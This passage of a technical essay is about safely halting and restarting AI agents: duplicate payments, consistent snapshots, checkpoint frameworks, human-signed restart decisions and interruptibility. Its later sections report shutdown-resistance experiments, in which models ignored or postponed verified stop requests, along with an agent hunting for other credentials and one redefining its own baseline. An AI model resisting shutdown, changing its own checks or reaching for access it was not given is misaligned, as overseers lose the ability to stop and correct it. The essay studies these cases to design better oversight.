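| In-flight actions | They may have succeeded, failed or half finished | Find out the outcome from the outside system |

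The harness can save the context, the plan and undelivered messages completely, because they are only data. A saved copy of locks, credentials and approvals records what the agent held when it stopped, but the lock server or key store determines what it holds now. In Tallam's architecture, an agent can use only permissions that are shared by everyone in the chain that delegated the task and have not expired, so it can resume with fewer permissions than it had before the pause.

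Restoring an earlier state can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. In a small test reported in *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a service that checked only whether an approval was genuine accepted it a second time, while a service that kept a list of used approvals refused it.

Saved notes can change meaning if they use words like "today". If an agent notes on Monday that it should "use today's exchange rate" and resumes on Wednesday, it will use Wednesday's rate. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,357 references of this kind, such as "now", "currently" and "this environment", in 1,735 test runs of agents. It recommends saving exact times, versions and names instead.

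### An invoice paid but not recorded

Suppose the shop adds an agent that pays suppliers. It handles a $900 invoice in four steps:

1. The agent reads the invoice and gets a manager's approval.
2. The harness sends the payment request to the bank.
3. The bank pays the supplier.
4. The agent marks the invoice as paid in the shop's accounts.

The monitor pauses the agent just after step 2. When the agent resumes, the accounts still show the invoice as unpaid. The request may have got lost, the bank may still be processing it, or the supplier may already have the money. The agent can't tell from the saved state which of these happened.

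If the agent sends the payment again, the supplier gets $900 twice unless the first request was lost. Marking the invoice as paid before sending the request doesn't solve the problem, because a pause between the two steps can leave the supplier unpaid. Wu and colleagues tried both orders in 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed outside resources, and deliberately caused a failure between the action and its record. After recovery, 90 workflows went wrong when the action came first and 93 when the record came first. These figures don't measure how often failures occur at that point, but they show that neither order protects against one.

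A better method is to make operations idempotent, so that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. Setting the number of lamps in stock to 12 is idempotent, but subtracting one lamp is not. A payment becomes idempotent if the harness attaches an idempotency key, the kind of identifier that the models in *RetryBench* had to reuse. When a second request arrives with the same key, the bank returns the result of the first and doesn't pay again. The harness has to save the key before it sends the request, and the bank has to keep it for longer than the pause. If the bank deletes keys after a day, repeating the request after a two-day pause could cause a second payment.

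Language-model agents complicate this because the model may rewrite the request after a restart. Zheng and colleagues restored an agent to a point just before a transfer it had already made. In all ten trials, the agent produced a new identifier and the simulated bank paid twice. Ten runs without a restore produced no duplicates. The experiment used only one model, but the remedy is the same for any model. The harness should save the whole request and resend it unchanged. Zheng and colleagues also propose, but have not yet tested, a log of irreversible actions that a second model checks each new request against after a restore. If the request means the same as an earlier one, the agent gets the recorded result. Otherwise, the software blocks the request until someone confirms that it is a new action.

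The agent can also ask the bank whether it made the payment. If it did, the agent only has to update the accounts. If the bank reports no such payment, the original request could still be waiting in a queue, and if the agent then sends a new request with a new identifier, the bank may pay both.

Finally, the shop can correct a double payment afterwards with a compensating action, here a request to the supplier to return the second $900. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem built a method on this idea in their 1987 paper *Sagas*. A saga splits a long job into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and gives each step a compensating step C. The system then either completes the whole job or, if it has to give up after step j, runs

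T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

Compensating for an action does not restore the earlier state exactly. A supplier that refunds a payment has still had the use of the money, and may be slow to return it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a holiday. The agent can get a refund for the flight and cancel the hotel for a fee, but it cannot unsend the confirmation email.

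| Method | If the request got lost | If the bank has already paid | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind repetition | Pays once | Pays twice | Nothing |
| Repetition with the same identifier | Pays once | Pays once | A bank that still recognises the identifier |
| Query, then pay if necessary | Pays once | Pays once, if the answer is final | A way to look up the payment |
| Compensation | Does not help | Recovers a duplicate payment | A supplier who returns the money |

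The shop should use a saved identifier if the bank supports one, and otherwise query the bank and wait for a final answer. It should use compensation only for duplicates that still get through. If the bank offers neither identifiers nor a lookup, a person should settle the matter before the agent pays anything.

### Two agents saved at different moments

When several agents resume, their saved states must also be consistent with each other. Suppose a customer returns a lamp, and at 12:01 the refund agent tells the stock agent to add one lamp to its count. The harness saves the refund agent's state at 12:00 and the stock agent's at 12:02.

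```
                12:00           12:01           12:02
REFUND AGENT ---[saved]---------sends------------------->
                                   \
                                    \
STOCK AGENT  ------------------------receives---[saved]-->
```

Each saved state is accurate, but the two could never have existed at the same time. If the shop restores both, the stock agent has a record of a message that the refund agent has not yet sent. The refund agent then sends it again, and the stock count rises by two for a single lamp.

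If the harness had saved the stock agent at 12:00 and the refund agent at 12:02, the refund agent would have a record of sending a message that the stock agent had not received. Both states could have existed at the same moment during normal operation, because messages take time to arrive. This causes no trouble if the harness also saved the message and delivers it after the restart. Otherwise, the lamp is never added to the count.

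A snapshot of several agents is consistent if, for every event it includes, it also includes the events that led to it. In symbols, if S is the set of events in the snapshot and d → e means that d led to e, directly or through a chain of messages, then

e ∈ S and d → e imply d ∈ S.

The snapshot in the drawing breaks this rule because it includes the receipt of the message but not the sending.

In 1985, K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport published a way to take consistent snapshots without stopping the system. It assumes that no message gets lost and that messages between any two participants arrive in the order they were sent. With two agents it works like this:

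1. The harness saves the refund agent and immediately sends a special message, called a marker, from it to the stock agent.
2. When the marker arrives, the harness saves the stock agent before that agent handles anything else, and sends a marker back.
3. The harness records every message that reaches the refund agent after step 1 and before the returning marker. These messages were in transit, and they belong to the snapshot.

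If the refund agent sends the message about the lamp after step 1, the message reaches the stock agent after the marker does. The harness has already saved the stock agent by then, so the saved state cannot include a message that the refund agent, as saved, has yet to send. With more agents, each one sends a marker to every agent it can message.

Pausing all the agents can make this simpler. If the harness also controls every channel between them, it can hold undelivered messages and save everything while nothing is changing. It needs the markers when some agents must keep working during the save.

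### Why a snapshot cannot include the bank

Neither method covers the bank, which does not respond to markers and keeps working when the shop's agents pause. If the shop restores its agents to their state at 12:00, a payment made at 12:01 still stands, but the agents have no memory of it. The harness therefore needs a log of outside actions that it never rolls back.

Another approach is to delay irreversible actions. Mohammadi and colleagues built software that takes reversible actions, such as making a refundable booking, immediately and prepares a compensating action for each. It keeps changes that are easy to hold back, such as edits to local files, in a staging area. It takes irreversible actions, such as sending emails, only when the whole job is ready to be made final. If the job is halted before then, no emails have been sent. Similarly, the staging step in Gu and Zhu's release process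 allowed a freeze to take effect before publication.

Mohammadi and colleagues compared methods in 500 trials in which a job had to be abandoned and its email should never have gone out.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation after the fact | 400 |
| Restoring a saved state and repeating the work | 200 |
| Holding emails until the job is final | 0 |
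| The same, with emails wrongly classed as reversible | 300 |

Two older methods also scored zero when set up to hold back emails, so the delay matters more than the particular software. The last row shows how much depends on the person who classifies the actions. Delay does not help with a job that has two irreversible actions, because a failure between them leaves only the first done.

### What current agent frameworks save

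Developers usually build agents with a framework, software that runs the agent's steps and saves states it can return to, called checkpoints. Wu and colleagues examined five systems in detail.

| System | What a checkpoint contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results and pending steps | Files and running programs |
| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs and the agents' memory | Files and running programs |
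| Hermes | Project files; a restore also takes back the latest turn of the conversation | The rest of the conversation, running programs and files over 10 MB |
| Cline | Project files and the task history, which users can restore together or separately | Running programs |
| E2B | All files and memory of the virtual machine the agent works in, including running programs | Anything outside that machine |

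Wu and colleagues then ran 347 tasks on each system, restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from each run and looked for mismatches.

| Problem after the restore | Share of 1,735 runs |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint lacked something the agent needed | 67% |
| Restored parts came from different moments | 28% |
| The outside world had changed in a way that mattered | 11% |
| Repeating the same work gave a different result | 68% |
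| An outside action had happened, but its record was gone | 2% |

All the cases that combined parts from different moments came from Hermes and Cline, which can restore project files without the matching conversation. An agent might then remember that its tests passed while the files have returned to the version before the repair. E2B had no such cases and no missing internal state, because it saves the whole machine at once. The 2% is a poor guide for an agent that makes payments, since few of the tasks involved outside services. The researchers counted any mismatch that could have changed a task's outcome, so the other shares don't measure how often damage actually occurred.

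Frameworks also differ on whether a resumed agent repeats finished work. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, compared what five of them did with what their documentation promised:

- CrewAI's documentation promises to resume without rerunning completed work, but the framework ran completed steps again, including steps with outside effects.
- LlamaIndex Workflows may repeat the work that precedes a wait, and its documentation tells developers to make that work safe to repeat.
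- LangGraph did not repeat finished tasks after a pause for human input, but did repeat them after a crash.
- Pydantic-graph could not resume at all after a crash in the middle of a step.
- AutoGen AgentChat was the only one to reject a tampered saved state with an error.

A developer who moves a payment agent from one framework to another may therefore introduce double payments without warning. Khan tested particular releases, and later ones may behave differently, but the repetition in CrewAI occurred in every tested release that had the restore feature.

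The resume command can arrive twice, for example if two operators click the button at the same time. When Khan had several processes resume the same pause simultaneously, in 36 of 40 test conditions the action awaiting approval ran once for every process. Making each process claim the approval in a shared database before doing anything fixed the problem, and only one process went ahead in each of ten repetitions.

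Khan also proved that a resume command needs a label, for much the same reason that a payment needs an identifier. A second identical command may be an accidental copy, which the software should ignore, or a deliberate request to run the step again. The software cannot distinguish the two without a label, so whatever it does will be wrong in one of the cases.

### How much research there is on rollback

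The survey *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., June 2026) classifies 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. Retrieving stored information appears in 269 of them, writing it in 200, and rollback in 27. None reports how often recovery from corrupted state succeeds or what resources it uses.

The 27 works cover three abilities: reverting a stored fact, undoing a partly finished task, and reversing an effect on the outside world. The last is the rarest, and the shop needs it after a double payment. Ding and colleagues describe their collection as a map of the field, not a complete count. But they ran extra searches for work on rollback and related topics, so a lack of searching is unlikely to be the only reason the number is low.

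Researchers have some measurements of how well agents recover from failed tool calls, which is an easier problem than recovering from corrupted memory. Mohammadi and colleagues gave an agent 30 customer-service tasks and made tool calls fail 30% of the time. Their software completed 17 tasks without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes. Restoring a checkpoint and repeating the work completed 16, and six other approaches completed at most 7% of the tasks. The simpler checkpoint method therefore did about as well as their software here, although it did much worse in the email experiment.

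### An old state or a clean start

Restoring the saved state makes sense when something outside the agent caused the halt, such as a false alarm or a bank outage. If something in the agent's memory caused the halt, restoring that memory may bring the fault back.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced the failures of 95 multi-agent runs to their origins. They judged that returning the agent's own state to the moment before the error would have been enough to recover 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated the error. In the other four, the error had spread to shared information, which restoring one agent does not correct.

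The age of the checkpoint matters too. In the runs where Wang and colleagues could measure when the error entered, it typically did so about 18% of the way through, so a checkpoint from the middle of a run would usually contain it already. The agents or their software responded to a problem in 34 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it.

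A language model did the annotation, and nobody reran the tasks to test whether restoring a checkpoint would have worked. Most runs involved answering questions and had hardly any effect on outside systems. The study gives good reason to doubt that restoring a checkpoint is a general fix, but the exact proportions may not hold for agents halted by a monitor.

Starting clean removes the false belief, but also the agent's knowledge of what it has already done. A new copy of the payment agent will pay any invoice the accounts list as unpaid. A clean start is safe only if the harness has kept a separate record of outside actions and of approvals already used. The new copy should receive the original task, that record with every outcome confirmed, and any approvals that are still valid. When the shop repaired the faulty refund agent, it likewise rebuilt the list of paid refunds from the bank's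 statement, not from the agent's memory.

Some errors survive both restoring an old checkpoint and starting a new copy of the agent. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own account Alex Turner, sent its question to the wrong person and waited 81 turns for a reply. Neither method would change the account's name back. Ding and colleagues point out that deleting a record often leaves summaries made from it in place, so false information can also remain in shared notes.

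A compromise is to restore an earlier state and add a short account of what went wrong. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and working environment together and keeps a memory of earlier attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) lets the agent request its own rollback if it gives a concrete reason, and carries a lesson back to the earlier state. The account may keep the agent from repeating its mistake. But an agent with a false belief may draw a false lesson from it, so after a safety halt someone other than that agent should write or check the account.

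Before choosing between a clean start and restoring the old state, the shop should store a copy of the halted state where the agents cannot change it, because it may be the only evidence of the cause. If the cause remains unclear, a clean start is safer for an agent that spends money, since the drawback is mostly repeated work. For an agent that has worked on an analysis for two days and has no access to outside systems, restoring the old state and checking its conclusions may be better.

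## Who may restart a halted system

Once the shop has repaired the refund agent or prepared a clean copy, someone has to order the restart. The repair agent could do this within seconds at any hour, but the shop may have ordered the halt because it no longer trusts its agents. A person is a safer choice, but slower and sometimes unavailable. Laws that require a way to stop AI systems do not specify whether a person or an agent must order the restart.

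### The case for halts that agents cannot undo

The argument for keeping agents away from the restart has three premises:

1. When the shop orders a halt, it often doesn't know which agents are faulty.
2. Any restart path that a healthy agent can use is also open to a faulty one.
3. Some faulty agents would use it.

If all three hold, a halt that agents can undo will sometimes fail in exactly the cases it exists for.

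The first premise is plausible because a double refund can have several causes. The refund agent may have lost track of its payments, or the stock agent may have given it wrong data. The third premise doesn't require a hostile agent, because a repair agent that mistakes a halted process for a crashed one will restart it as part of its job. Agents have also worked around obstacles without permission. For example, a Claude Code agent that hit a login error searched for other credentials.

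The second premise is the weakest. It holds if a restart needs only a key, because a key shows which agent is calling, not whether that agent works properly. But a restart can also require something no agent can supply, such as a person's approval. The argument therefore rules out restarts that agents can complete alone, but still allows agents to do part of the work.

### The case against relying on scarce outsiders

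The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. The few people who can lift a halt will sometimes be out of reach.
2. Some systems do harm by standing still.
3. Operators who expect a slow restart will hesitate to order a halt.

The robotaxi failures in Wuhan and San Francisco support the first two. The third matters most because it means a halt designed for maximum safety can make a system less safe. Suppose a fault in the refund agent would cost the shop $10,000 and a halt would prevent the whole loss. If the shop can restart within minutes and a halt costs it $500, halting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 5%. If the halt lasts overnight and costs $5,000, that threshold rises to 50%, and an operator who reasons this way will keep running an agent with a 40% chance of a fault.

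There is some evidence of such hesitation. Vermeer told Hall that companies lack the incentive to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown hurts their competitive position and disrupts their operations. In machinery, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard on emergency stops (ISO 13850), requires a design in which nobody has to consider the effects before pressing the button.

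People also hesitate to stop a system when restarting it is easy. Perez describes a man who got caught in an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee pressed the stop button, and he died ten days later. Airline pilots must abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3% of such approaches. Quick restarts would therefore remove one reason to hesitate, but not all.

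### Repair from inside, permission from outside

A middle position lets agents prepare the recovery and leaves the permission to restart with a person. In the five-state model of the refund agent, "repair" leads from H1 (halted and faulty) to H0 (halted and healthy), and "resume" leads from H0 back to normal operation. The repair agent may trigger the first event but only a person may trigger the second. Its permissions during a halt could look like this:

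| The repair agent can | The repair agent cannot |
|---|---|
| Read the bank's statement and the halted agent's log | Change either of them |
| Rebuild the list of paid refunds in a separate copy | Send a payment |
| Ask for a restart | Approve one, issue keys or edit the stop policy |

The key for this work has to be stored outside the shared store, or the halt will revoke it along with the others.

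If the repair agent is also faulty, it cannot restart anything, but it can produce a wrong list that a tired operator may approve. Perez warns that an AI system can corrupt the evidence used to decide whether to stop it, and the same applies to a decision to restart. The operator therefore needs a check that doesn't pass through the agent, such as comparing the list's total with the one on the bank's own statement. If both agents run on the same model, one defect could affect both. A script that rebuilds the list without a model would avoid this.

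The arrangement helps less when few outsiders are available to approve a restart. Suppose the repair takes 30 minutes and the operator needs two hours to reach a computer. Finishing the repair before the operator arrives allows the restart to happen 30 minutes sooner, but the shop can't save more than the repair time. If no operator comes, the agent stays halted. The shop still has to decide how many people can approve a restart and what happens when none of them answers.

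### A reset that does not start the machine

Factories have long treated permission to restart and the restart itself as separate steps. Under ISO 13850, a single human action triggers the emergency stop. It then stays in force until a person resets it, and start commands have no effect in the meantime. The reset must be intentional, and it "shall not initiate machine start up" (ISO). Starting the machine takes another command:

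```
              reset                 start
  STOPPED ------------> READY ------------> RUNNING
     ^                                         |
     |                                         |
     +------------- emergency stop ------------+
```

Requiring a separate restart step protects a worker whose hand is still in the machine when a colleague releases the stop button. For agents, the danger is work that has piled up. After an hour's pause, the shop may have 360 complaints waiting and a refund request that the harness never sent. If lifting the halt also released this work, the agents would act on expired approvals and old data. With two steps, the operator can lift the halt, settle the in-flight actions and then start the agents in waves.

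Other rules make people look at a machine before they reset it. IDEC, a maker of emergency stop switches, quotes a clause requiring a machine's instructions to tell users to inspect it for the cause of the stop before resetting it. According to Pilz's *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine*, the standard allows a reset only at the device where someone triggered the stop, not from a central control room. A web page for controlling agents could follow these rules by showing the reason for each halt beside the button that lifts it and offering no button that lifts all halts at once.

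IDEC also describes a practice for maintenance when several people enter the danger zone. Each worker puts a padlock on the stop switch and keeps the key, so nobody can reset the switch until everyone has removed their own lock. This makes sense because each worker knows best whether they are clear of the machine. But if one of them goes home with their key, the machine stays off.

The standard also requires that an emergency stop leave other protective functions working, such as the release of trapped people (ISO). A halt that revokes the repair agent's key would violate this requirement if it were applied to agents.

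### Resume, deny or recalibrate

Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, proposes a protocol for deciding when a halted agent may continue. The software around the agent keeps a baseline, which is a fixed record of what it admits, and an estimate D of how far the agent has drifted. It halts the agent when its checks fail. If D falls below a threshold θ within a set time ΔT, the halt is transient and the software may resume by itself. The halt is persistent if

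D(t) ≥ θ for every moment t from t₀ to t₀ + ΔT,

where t₀ is the start of the window. A persistent halt needs a human decision.

The window ΔT determines how soon the software calls a person. If it is short, the software calls people for problems that would have passed, while a long window delays the repair. Fernandez measured how many steps six open models took to drift past the threshold, and recommends a window between three times the variation in that number across runs and half its average. For Google's Gemma 4, this gives between 16 and 132 steps. The largest of the six models never drifted that far in 500 steps, so the method gives no upper limit for it.

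The halted system must not be allowed to change its own baseline, because it could then end any halt by redefining its current behaviour as normal. The language model that controlled the distillation column did something similar when it adopted the drifted purity as its new target.

In a persistent halt, the software assembles the evidence: the time, the cause, the drift estimate, a unique number, and digital fingerprints of the baseline and the log. A registered person adds a decision, a reason and a scope, then signs the whole record with a private key. The signature prevents the system from forging a decision and the person from later denying it. There are three possible decisions:

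| Decision | Effect |
|---|---|
| Resume | The agent may continue once, within the stated scope |
| Deny | The software permanently bars the action in question |
| Recalibrate | The baseline changes, which nothing else can bring about |

Fernandez's main theorem is that every halt ends either when the software resumes after a transient halt or when a person signs a valid decision. In the proof, every halt is transient or persistent, and any halt that the software fails to resolve counts as persistent. The software cannot clear a persistent halt, because that would mean changing the baseline, so only a signed decision can end it.

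This shows that there are only two ways out, but not that anyone will take the second. The proof assumes that someone with a working key signs. Fernandez states that the theorem doesn't cover an unreachable signing device, a registry that is out of order or compromised signers. Another theorem guarantees bounded time only for assembling the evidence, not for the human decision. If the shop's operator can sign only after logging in through the shared store, and the halt revoked every key in it, the agent never restarts, even though the protocol works as designed.

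Under the protocol, the list of registered signers can change only through a signed recalibration. If the only signer loses the private key, nobody can authorise a replacement, and every later persistent halt is absorbing unless someone goes outside the protocol. A spare key in a safe would prevent this.

A halt also counts as "resolved" when a reviewer denies the request. If reviewers denied every request, all halts would be resolved but no agents would be working. To test for recovery, the designer still has to choose marked states and run the nonblocking test on the agents and signers together.

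Fernandez tested the protocol in a simulation with a mock language model, in ten runs of 1,000 steps each. Of 3,812 halts, the software resolved 2,012 by itself and the other 1,800 ended with a signed decision. But there was only one registered signer, who was always present, and a fixed rule based on the drift estimate made the decisions. With the default settings, the rule chose "resume" all 1,800 times. With lower thresholds, it resumed 1,037 times, denied 727 and recalibrated 36. The simulation confirms that the software routes each halt correctly. It does not measure how long a person would take to decide or how well they would judge, which a test with absent signers could begin to measure.

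The evidence on forgery is stronger. The software detected all 1,800 attempts to alter, forge or reuse a signed record. One of its defences rejects a decision if the evidence is more than 300 seconds old, which puts time pressure on the signer. An operator who studies the log for six minutes would need fresh evidence to sign. The limit is adjustable, and a separate check for repeated records already catches exact copies, so a shop could allow an hour.

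### How many signatures to require

A company can protect itself against a stolen key by requiring several signatures. Suppose three people at the shop hold keys. At the time of any halt, each is available with probability 0.9, and each key is compromised with probability 0.01. If a restart needs two signatures, the probability that enough holders are available is

3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972,

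and the probability that an attacker controls enough keys to restart the agents is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298.

The same calculation for one and three signatures gives:

| Signatures required | Enough holders available | Expected halts without enough signers, out of 50 | Enough keys compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.999 | 0.05 | 0.0297 |
| Two | 0.972 | 1.4 | 0.000298 |
| Three | 0.729 | 13.6 | 0.000001 |

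Requiring a second signature makes capture about 100 times less likely, and an operator that halts its agents weekly would have to wait for a signer once or twice a year. Requiring a third makes capture about a further 300 times less likely, but a required signer would be unavailable for more than a quarter of all halts. Two of three is the better choice unless a wrongful restart would be catastrophic. Fernandez suggests calculating a majority by rounding up half the number of holders and adding one, which gives three for three holders. A designer who used this formula would get the worst availability in the table while believing that two signatures were enough.

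All these figures assume that holders become unavailable independently of each other and that their keys are compromised independently, and neither assumption is likely to be quite true. If an outage locks out all three holders during 2% of halts, availability with two signatures falls from 0.972 to about 0.953. If the holders keep their keys in the same password manager and an attacker has broken into it with probability 0.001, the chance of capture is about 0.0013 with two signatures and 0.0010 with three, so the third signature adds hardly any security. Keeping the keys on different devices and the holders in different places would help more.

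Availability also depends on how long the shop can wait. If each holder responds within a day with probability 0.99, all three respond with probability 0.97. That is about the same as the chance of getting at least two of three responses when each holder responds with probability 0.9. A shop could therefore require one signature to restart an agent that only reads records, two for an agent that makes payments, and all three to change the stop policy, which can wait until the next day.

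### When nobody answers

Some requests will go unanswered however many signers there are, so the stop policy has to specify what happens then. It can let the agent resume after a time limit, as with the timeout τ in Tallam's pause, or keep it halted until someone decides.

Letting an agent resume if no reviewer responds within a time limit suits a halt that is mainly a precaution, on an agent whose mistakes the shop can reverse. The stock agent could resume after an hour if a wrong count is easy to correct. For an agent that makes payments, this default would treat a reviewer's absence as approval to resume paying. A faulty agent could also escape the halt if it can delay the reviewer's message until the limit passes.

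In older safety systems, the absence of a signal usually means danger. Perez cites the 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway, which required a driver whose train set off a small warning explosive on the rail to stop, then proceed cautiously, and to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. In many chemical plants, a loss of power or signal moves the process to its safe state.

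A stop that needs power to hold can fail when the power is cut, as happened at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013. An engineer left an oil train on a slope with too few hand brakes set, so the train also depended on air brakes that a running locomotive kept supplied. Firefighters putting out a fire in that locomotive shut it down, as their instructions required. The air leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the derailment and explosions killed 47 people (Perez). A harness that blocks payments only while it is running has the same weakness if agents can still reach the bank when the harness crashes.

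A company can also make continued operation depend on a regular signal. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop without it. Someone who wanted to keep a dangerous system running would then have to forge the message, whereas they could defeat an ordinary kill signal by blocking it.

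The drawback is that chips can stop by accident. At one message a minute, each chip should receive 525,600 messages a year. If each message independently has a one-in-a-million chance of getting lost, a chip that stops after one missed message has about a 41% chance of stopping by accident in a year. Stopping only after three missed messages in a row would almost eliminate this risk, but would delay an intended stop by about two minutes. The three-message rule would not help if the authorities' own servers failed, because every chip would then stop together, much as the AWS leases all expired during one outage.

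The designer also has to decide what happens when the signal returns. If the chips restart automatically, a brief interruption does little harm, but a deliberate stop ends as soon as anyone restores the signal. Under the machinery rule, the returning signal would only reset the chips, and starting them would require a separate command. Someone would then have to restart thousands of chips, and if the start command travels over a network that runs on those chips, it can't reach them and the system stays stopped.

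| What silence leads to | Suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A halted agent resumes | Reversible work and precautionary halts | A fault continues because nobody looked |
| A halted agent stays halted | Payments, deletions and suspected misconduct | Nobody comes, and people who depend on the agent wait |
| A running system stops | Systems that may block or ignore a stop order | One lost connection stops everything |

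A halted system can still take some steps while it waits for a person to restart it. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the harness could call the next key holder. After an hour, the harness could move the refund agent from a halt to a throttle, which would let it acknowledge complaints and prepare refunds but not pay them. Customers would at least get a reply, and a person would still decide whether to pay.

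Regulators have accepted open-ended waits for the most serious halts. The United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, without setting a date for its return. It lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. In June 2026, a US government order similarly led Anthropic to withdraw its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all users. Access returned in stages by 1 July, after the company had trained a filter against the method of bypassing safeguards that the government had cited (Perez). A passenger stranded in a robotaxi has no substitute during such a wait, whereas an airline can use other aircraft.

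### What learning agents make of being stopped

Repeatedly stopping and restarting an agent that learns from experience can also change how it behaves. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes inside. If it rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and each time a person shuts it down and carries it in, its average reward per trip falls to 0.5. The robot then learns to stay inside, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

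They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it learns to act as well as it would if nobody were going to interrupt it again. Whether this holds depends on a detail of the learning rule. The method called Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-term reward for action a in state s. After each step, which brings a reward r and leads to a new state s′, it updates the estimate:

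Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

Here α sets how fast the agent learns, γ sets how much later rewards count, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. An interruption may force the agent to take a worse action next, but the update uses the best one, so the interruption does not distort the estimate. A related method, Sarsa, uses the action the agent actually took, so it learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong show that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it instead uses the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption.

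The paper's proofs for both methods assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so they don't cover a halt that the agent can never leave. The paper also leaves scheduled interruptions for later work. An agent that knows it will be stopped at 2 a.m. should put its tasks in order beforehand, without resisting the stop.

In a system with several learning agents, one agent can learn from the interruptions of another. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often brakes by hand, which slows both cars. He doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely. When snow makes braking necessary, Adam can still press the brake but is afraid to.

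El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that agents can avoid this bias if each one observes the others' actions and uses a suitable learning rule, such as Q-learning. Agents that observe only their own actions cannot, because they mistake another agent's interruption for a property of the world. The remedy is to tell every agent when any of them has been interrupted and have them all discard their observations from that step. This works in the paper's model because interruptions change what agents do but not the consequences of a given set of actions. In other settings, discarding data can itself cause bias. For example, if the shop's monitor halts the refund agent mostly when large refunds go wrong, deleting those episodes from the training data would make large refunds look safer than they are.

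A deployed language model usually doesn't change while it works, so these theorems don't apply to it directly. Past halts can still influence it through the notes it keeps or through later training on its logs. Researchers have instead mostly studied whether such models stop when told to.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the evidence that models resist shutdown is weaker than it looks. In the experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, three models resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing them to allow the shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of runs. All the trials used one kind of task, in which continuing did no real harm. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by telling them exactly how to comply.

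*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) has since addressed the objection about a single task by testing a wider range. It inserted stop requests into recordings of 150 programming tasks and work sessions, and gave seven models a tool to check whether the request carried a valid signature. In 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of cases in the three sets of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate for any one model, at 11.7%, while Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.1%. Some models confirmed the signature and carried on anyway. Kimi K3 postponed one verified shutdown because its repair was "complete and unsubmitted".

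The signature check made a large difference for some models. In earlier runs without it, Fable 5 ignored 23% of the stop requests in one set of tasks and Kimi K3 ignored 29%. Biyani and colleagues also hid unauthorised stop requests in files that the agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored a genuine request, obeyed 26 of 32 unauthorised ones, while Qwen obeyed none. Signatures are therefore useful for stop orders as well as restarts, because a model needs to obey genuine requests without letting an attacker sabotage its work with false ones.

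These tests measure whether an agent stops itself. The dispute over restart paths depends more on whether an agent would restart another agent that someone had halted, and none of the trials gave the models a chance to do that. A team could test this by halting one agent in a copy of its system and watching whether the others restart it.

Thorstad also argues that technical methods for making agents accept shutdown greatly reduce the agents' performance. The shop may not need these methods, because a harness can pause an agent without its consent. The harness can still send the agent a signed request first, give it a minute to finish a database change and record any work in progress, and then pause it regardless of its reply.
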